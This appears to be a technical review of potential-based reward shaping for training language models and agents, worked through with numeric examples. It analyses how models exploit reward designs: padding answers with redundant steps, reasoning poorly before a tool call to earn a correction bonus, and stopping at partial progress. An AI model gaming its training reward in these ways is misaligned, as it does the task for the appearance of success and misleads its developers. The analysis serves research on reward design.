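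Reward models that differ only by a prompt-dependent amount are interchangeable, so developers needn't worry about which of them they get. But whether these models are right depends on the people who made the comparisons, the answers they saw and how well the network generalises from those comparisons.

When a task has a trustworthy test of success, Bahrpeyma suggests keeping that test as the reward and using learned judgements as the potential. Müller and Kudenko's robot-arm experiments take this approach, and their agents learned the door task even when the vision-language model's judgements were entirely wrong. If those judgements had been the reward, a better agent would have followed them more closely.

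Suppose a program checks a language model's final answer to a mathematical problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, while a learned judge assigns a potential to each unfinished answer. If the judge gives 0.8 to a line of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, the model gains 0.8 on entering it and loses 0.8 on finishing, so a correct answer is still worth 1 more than a wrong one. The judge's mistake may waste a great deal of training, but it can't make the wrong answer optimal.

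A learned score used only as a potential can be trusted because it can't change what counts as success, but this also limits its use. If two answers both pass the check, and one is clear while the other is rude and confusing, the potential can't give the clear one a higher total reward. Where no check exists, the potential is the only source of reward, so every answer earns zero in total and all of them are optimal. For advice, summaries and most conversation, people's preferences are the only available account of what a good answer is. Developers who want a model to act on those preferences have to let the learned score change the optimal policy and accept that its errors can change it too.

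<!-- Editor's note, not part of the text: Fluri et al., "The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions", is left out although the brief asks for it. The research tool marked the paper "not to be used", and the supplied post is the paper's own summary, so the mark seemed to cover it. If it does not, the result belongs under "Errors that no potential explains". -->

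## Step-by-step rewards for language models and agents

A program that checks final answers gives a language model one number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. If the answer is wrong, that number doesn't show which step went wrong. Many developers therefore add process rewards, which score the intermediate steps of an answer or of an agent's task.

As in the previous section, the state is the text so far, but each action now adds a whole step, such as a line of algebra. When an agent uses a tool, the tool's output is also added to the text. The text only grows, so the model can't return to an earlier state as the agent in the corridor could. But it can always write another step like the last one, and if every step earns a reward, this raises its total reward just as another lap of the corridor would.

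### Adding up the scores

Suppose a learned scorer gives 0.9 to every sound step, and a correct final answer earns a further 1. A ten-step solution with the correct answer then earns 10, while a model that restates what it already knows for twenty steps and gets the answer wrong earns 18. This can happen even if the scorer judges every step correctly, because adding up the scores rewards extra steps.

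Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this behaviour in trained models, which collected reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. One fix they tried subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't add reward. With a threshold of 0.8, a step scored 0.9 gets nothing and a step scored 0.5 loses 0.3. However, ten steps scored 0.7 lose 1 in total while two such steps lose 0.2, which favours short answers over careful ones. Their other fix rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that most of the scores cancel.

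*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum, so a step's value is the lowest score from that step to the end. Ten steps at 0.9 and twenty steps at 0.9 are both worth 0.9, and one bad step at 0.2 lowers the whole answer to 0.2. In the paper's experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum matched training on checked answers in about 30% of the training steps. The minimum removes the reward for length, but a wrong answer whose weakest step scores 0.9 still scores higher than a correct one whose weakest step scores 0.5. The paper's best model also used a small share of checked answers.

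### Paying for the change in score

If each step's reward is the score after it minus the score before it, the rewards for an answer add up to the last score minus the first, however many steps there are. The first score is the same for every answer to a prompt, but the last depends on the answer, so it must be set to zero, as in the previous section, to avoid changing which answer is best. The final step's reward then cancels whatever the earlier steps had gained.

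A designer might hope to keep the last score and simply give it a small weight. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the weight is 0.3, the last score adds at most 0.3, so every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one. But a model often can't be sure of getting an answer right. Suppose it can attack a problem in two ways:

| Method | Chance of a correct answer | Last score | Expected reward |
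|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 |
| Polished | 40% | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.67 |

Training favours the polished method, which fails more often. A model able to write a correct answer every time would still do so. The reward change therefore preserves the optimal behaviour in this case, but it alters how policies rank against each other.

In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan and colleagues (2024) divide a reward model's score among the tokens of an answer according to the model's attention weight on each one. They show that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The total for each answer stays the same, so the ranking of whole answers can't change.

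The attention weights depend on the finished answer, though, so the amount credited to an early token depends on later ones. Suppose a model has written the first of two tokens and is choosing the second. One choice leads to an answer worth 1, with a tenth of the attention on the second token, so that token earns 0.1. The other leads to an answer worth 0.5, with four fifths of the attention on the second token, so it earns 0.4. A learner that counts only the rewards still to come would pick the worse answer. This can't happen with an ordinary potential, because the potential of the text so far is already fixed when the model chooses the next token.

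### One difference or the whole sum

The cancellation also requires the learner to add the later differences to the current one, but many methods for language models credit each step only with its own difference.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) describes a method that rewards a step by how much it raises the chance that a second model, the "prover", will finish the problem correctly. Adding a given step to a text always produces the same new text, so this reward is exactly a potential difference, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. If the learner summed these differences to the end, with zero potential for finished answers, their sum would act as a baseline and leave the average update unchanged.

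Setlur and colleagues instead weight each step by the trained model's chance of success after it, plus a multiple of how much the step changes the prover's chance of success. Suppose the trained model succeeds 80% of the time after step X and 60% after step Y, while the prover succeeds 30% of the time after X and 70% after Y. With equal weights, X scores 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and Y scores 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, leaving out the prover's chance before the step, which is the same for both. The update favours Y, although the trained model does better after X. Using the prover may be worth this risk, since it can supply information that the trained model's rare successes don't. Setlur and colleagues report that training needed five to six times fewer samples than with outcome rewards, and ended with accuracy more than 6% higher.

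The change in potential over a single step is a sound guide to how good that step was if the potential is the chance of success of the model being trained, because the change is then the step's advantage. Other potentials may mislead when each step is judged only by its own change. If the changes are summed to the end of the episode, any potential leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) tests this distinction on a task whose best policy can be computed. An agent must identify a hidden target by calling tools, and may answer at any time. Each call gives noisy evidence and carries a penalty. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on several rewards and compared their choices with those of known algorithms. Networks trained on the outcome behaved most like the optimal planner, while those trained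 on immediate progress behaved most like a short-sighted rule that picks whichever tool helps most at the current step. A third group, trained on the outcome reward plus a deliberately distorted potential difference, also behaved like the optimal planner. The distortion changed the reward for each step but cancelled in the sum.

The short-sighted rule goes wrong when the benefit of a call comes later. Suppose an agent can make two tool calls and would guess right 50% of the time without them. Calling tool P first raises this to 60%, but a second call can't raise it further. Calling tool Q first changes nothing by itself but allows a second call that raises it to 90%. The short-sighted rule counts only the change from the first call, so P gets 0.1 and Q gets 0, even though the total gain over both calls is 0.1 with P and 0.4 with Q.

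Wu and colleagues also gradually increased how much credit an action received for later progress. With no such credit, the networks followed the short-sighted rule. They began to agree more with the optimal planner than with that rule once the weight on each further step reached a value between 0.5 and 0.7. On the histories tested, the reward stopped favouring any wrong action only once the weight reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and immediate progress, though that test didn't include the potential difference.

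### Normalising over a group

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

An exact potential difference has no effect on this calculation. It lowers the total reward of every answer by the potential of the prompt, so the average falls by the same amount and the standard deviation doesn't change. For example, suppose a prompt has a potential of 0.4, finished answers have a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. The model samples three answers of two steps each, and only the first is correct.

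| Answer | Outcome | Potential after step 1 | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Third | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Normalising the totals gives the same advantages as normalising the outcomes. Normalising the six step rewards together gives something else:

| Answer | From outcomes | From shaped totals | Step 1 by itself | Step 2 by itself |
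|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Second | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.69 | −1.67 |
| Third | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.20 |

The second answer's first step now has a positive advantage, although the answer was wrong. A designer may want this, since the step led to a promising position and the mistake came afterwards. But if the scorer was wrong to give that position a potential of 0.6, the update encourages a bad step, and the matching penalty falls on whatever the model wrote next.

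Adding up the normalised rewards doesn't restore the guarantee when answers differ in length. The average step reward in the example is slightly negative, so subtracting it gives every step a small bonus. If one of the answers had an extra step that left the potential unchanged, that step would earn zero before normalisation and about 0.09 after it. In a group that succeeds more often than the prompt's potential predicts, the average is positive and such a step has a negative normalised reward. Normalisation therefore rewards the model for padding its answers to some prompts and shortening its answers to others.

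Any reported improvement from a potential under GRPO must therefore come from using the potential step by step or from breaking one of the theorem's premises, not from adding an exact potential difference to each answer's total reward.

### Five systems from 2026

Five recent papers cite potential-based shaping in this setting. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) trains models to write formal proofs, which the program Lean checks. The model in *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) train agents on long tasks in simulated environments, such as heating a mug and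 putting it in a cabinet.

| System | Potential | How the system estimates it | What its designers claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | Chance of a correct answer if the model stops now | Several short forced answers at each of 8 or 16 points | The discount changes the original policy; correct answers still outscore wrong ones |
| Lean tactic scores | Ideally, the chance of completing the proof | No estimate; fixed scores stand in for its changes | A conceptual framework, with no guarantee |
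| TACO | Whether the model's current answer is right | One forced answer before the tool branch and one after | A "soundness argument", not an end-to-end guarantee |
| PGPO | Average return after a given observation | Other attempts at the same task | A training signal without policy invariance |
| World Potential Model | Progress along a list of milestones | The judgement of a fixed language model | Not policy-invariant shaping |

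None of the five claims that its complete training method preserves the optimal policy.

### A discount that depends on length

SHAPE divides an answer into segments and gives each one the outcome reward plus 0.3 times

γ_k Φ(end of segment) − Φ(start of segment).

The factor γ_k is close to 1 for a short segment and falls to 0.9 for a long one. The expression equals the plain change in potential minus (1 − γ_k)Φ(end), a term that penalizes length. If a long segment leaves the model's chance of a correct answer unchanged, the penalty is 0.0125 when that chance is 1/8 and 0.0875 when it is 7/8. The model is therefore penalized less for writing at length when it is unlikely to reach a correct answer than for continuing when it probably has one.

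This breaks the rule that the discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the return. Ai and colleagues chose this deliberately to get shorter answers than the outcome reward alone would produce. They prove instead that any correct answer earns a higher total than any wrong one as long as the weight on the shaping term is below 0.5. Their proof counts the outcome reward once for every segment. Counting it once per answer makes the condition stricter, but their settings still meet it. With sixteen segments, shaping can narrow the gap of 1 between a correct and a wrong answer to the same prompt by at most 0.3 × (1 + 15 × 0.1) = 0.75. As with the terse and polished methods, though, this doesn't guarantee that policies that are only sometimes right keep their ranking.

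The model also doesn't learn from the totals in the proof, since each segment receives only its own difference. Ai and colleagues show how this affects the choice of discount. If γ_k could fall to 0.7, a long segment that raised the chance of a correct answer from 5/8 to 7/8 would receive 0.7 × 7/8 − 5/8 = −0.0125, so it would be penalised for making progress. They report that training collapsed at that setting. In exact shaping, a negative reward for a good step does no harm because later terms make up for it.

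On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SHAPE answered 54.7% of questions correctly and used 4,165 tokens on average, compared with 52.1% and 6,111 tokens when trained with outcome-only GRPO. Gains were similar for two other models. Fixing the discount at 0.9 for every segment raised token use by 13% and 22% on two competition benchmarks, so the discount's dependence on length contributes to the saving.

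Ai and colleagues also compare SHAPE with an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT). In their formulation, MRT gives each segment the outcome R plus a multiple of R − Φ(start). They argue that a model could exploit this by deliberately lowering its potential to collect a larger bonus for recovering, and they report late spikes in how often MRT's potential fell. However, R − Φ(start) is the sum of the potential differences from that segment to the end, if the last potential equals R. Φ(start) is fixed before the segment begins, so in a plain policy-gradient update it is only a baseline. The recovery bonus is not credited to the segment that caused the fall. On average, MRT should therefore update the model in the same direction as the outcome reward, and the spikes may have another cause.

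A designer who wants short answers and a guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged could discount the outcome. If each segment multiplies the value of everything after it by γ_k, and the shaping term uses the same γ_k, the potentials cancel again. The preference for short answers is then part of the task reward, where the designer can see how much accuracy it trades for brevity.

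### Scores from a proof checker

A formal proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them contain errors. Kim and Yun use these reports to score every tactic. If the proof passes, each tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first faulty one score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1. During training, they subtract the group's success rate from each score and add the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually determines what kind of tactic it is.

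Kim and Yun relate these scores to an ideal potential, the chance that the proof so far can still lead to a valid one, which would rise with each sound tactic and drop to zero at the first error. They don't estimate this potential, but they show that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences of some potential, by setting the potential at the end to zero and working backwards. However, this works for any list of numbers. For a successful proof with three tactics, the starting potential must be −3. For a failed attempt at the same theorem, with scores of −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, it must be 0.25. Both start from the same state, so no single function of state produces both lists of scores, and the 1999 theorem doesn't apply. Kim and Yun state that they claim no guarantee.

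Summing the scores would also reward longer proofs, since a valid proof with five tactics would total 5 and one with three would total 3. Kim and Yun tried a version that adds up later rewards and found it unstable. With 64 attempts per theorem, it proved 57.5% of the problems in MiniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 59.2% when each tactic was credited only with its own score. Outcome-only training reached 57.9% and the starting model 56.7%. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, none of the methods clearly improved on the starting model's 19.1%.

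The fixed scores can also fail to reflect poor strategy. In one failed proof that Kim and Yun examine, the model substituted particular numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that can't solve the remaining problem. The earlier tactics were valid but didn't advance the proof, and they received only the milder penalty. A good estimate of the ideal potential would have stayed the same or fallen as the model wrote them.

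### A bonus for useful tool calls

The simplest tool-use bonus gives a fixed reward for every call. If that reward is 0.1, ten pointless calls earn as much as a correct answer. TACO instead bases the reward on whether the call changes the answer from wrong to right or right to wrong. It interrupts the model before the call and makes it answer at once, then does the same after the call and the reasoning that follows. A checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the reward for the call is the second score minus the first.

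| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 2 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −2 |

Feng and colleagues compared the two right-hand columns. A model trained on the difference averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, and one trained on the sum averaged 67.5%. Accuracy reward rose faster with the sum early in training, but then levelled off and finished below standard GRPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model writing its conclusion early, where the first probe would copy it. This raises both scores, so the sum grows while the difference stays the same.

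The difference has its own weakness, since it can reward the model for reasoning badly before a tool call. A potential difference is harmless because its first term belongs to a state that the policy can't influence, but here the first term belongs to the text just before the call, which the model wrote. If the model reasons its way to the right answer and then calls the tool, it earns nothing for the call. If it reasons badly and the tool corrects it, it earns 2, which at TACO's weight of 0.15 adds 0.3 to the reward before normalisation. Rewarding the change in score during the earlier reasoning too would cancel this advantage, and also setting the last potential to zero would leave only the outcome reward.

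The small weight limits the incentive to reason badly. A second component of TACO, which may matter as much, determines which parts of the text receive credit for the final answer. For instance, if the model was already right before the call, the earlier reasoning receives the credit instead of the code. Without this component, the average fell from 72.0% to 70.0%. TACO also omits the difference when a call turns a right answer wrong, so only the final-answer reward penalises the call. This is a further departure from exact shaping, because the differences cancel only if the negative ones are included too. Across all twelve benchmarks, the full system averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier agent of its kind.

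### Credit for steps in failed attempts

If every attempt in a group fails, all the outcomes are equal and the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. PGPO uses other attempts at the same task to identify which steps in a failed attempt were good. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which two agents fail to put a mug in a closed cabinet. Both reach the cabinet, but one opens it while the other repeats the command to go there, and both later wander off.

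Suppose attempts that passed through "the cabinet is closed" had an average return of 0.3, and those that passed through "the cabinet is open" averaged 0.6. Opening the cabinet then earns 0.3, and going to it again earns nothing. PGPO normalises these differences among all actions taken from the same observation. It subtracts the same starting potential for every action in the group, so normalisation cancels that potential and compares the actions only by the average returns of the observations they led to. This is sensible if the averages are good estimates of value, but they may not be, because PGPO matches observations by their exact text, and the text for an open cabinet is the same whether or not the agent has heated the mug.

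PGPO adds this signal to an existing one based on each attempt's own return, and gives it less weight on tasks where most attempts succeed. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 89.7% of the time with the existing signal alone and 80.3% with the potential-based signal alone. Combining the two raised the success rate to 93.0% with the varying weight, but gave only 87.6% without it. In unfamiliar rooms and with a 7-billion-parameter model, PGPO reached 90.8%, slightly below two earlier methods at about 92%. The potential therefore seems to help as a supplement when weighted appropriately, which is all that Zheng and colleagues claim.

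World Potential Model takes its potential from a language model's general knowledge. It uses a description of the task and one successful demonstration to prepare a list of milestones, each with a value between 0 and 1. A language model that receives no further training then estimates which milestone the agent has reached. The model used in the training experiments correctly identified the agent's milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

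Zhao and colleagues do add up the later differences, but with a steeper discount, γρ, than the γ in the shaping term. When ρ is below 1, the potential of the situation k steps ahead therefore has a weight of γ^k(1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1). Schulman and colleagues' advantage estimate leaves similar terms, but those use a critic's values as estimates of future reward. Here the potential measures what the agent has already done, so the leftover terms reward early progress for its own sake. For example, two failed three-step attempts might both end halfway along the list, one getting there on its first step and the other on its last. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, their returns are 0.5 and 0.125 respectively, whereas with ρ = 1 both are 0.5.

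With ρ = 1 the intermediate potentials cancel, but the potential of the last situation remains, so the agent is rewarded for partial progress even when the attempt fails. Suppose an agent can either get 80% of the way and stop, or take a risk that completes the task with probability p and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Completing the task earns 1 for the outcome and 1 for the last milestone. Without discounting, taking the risk earns 2p on average and stopping earns 0.8, so the agent stops whenever p is below 0.4. Under the outcome reward alone, stopping would earn nothing, so the agent would take the risk whenever p is above 0.

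In six comparisons across three models and two environments, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents trained with outcome-only GRPO. The average gain was 5.1 percentage points, and the largest was from 66.4% to 74.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the potential, since the new method also credits individual steps and uses a successful demonstration of each task. To test whether the departure from exact shaping helps, researchers would need to train the same agents with ρ = 1 and a final potential of zero.
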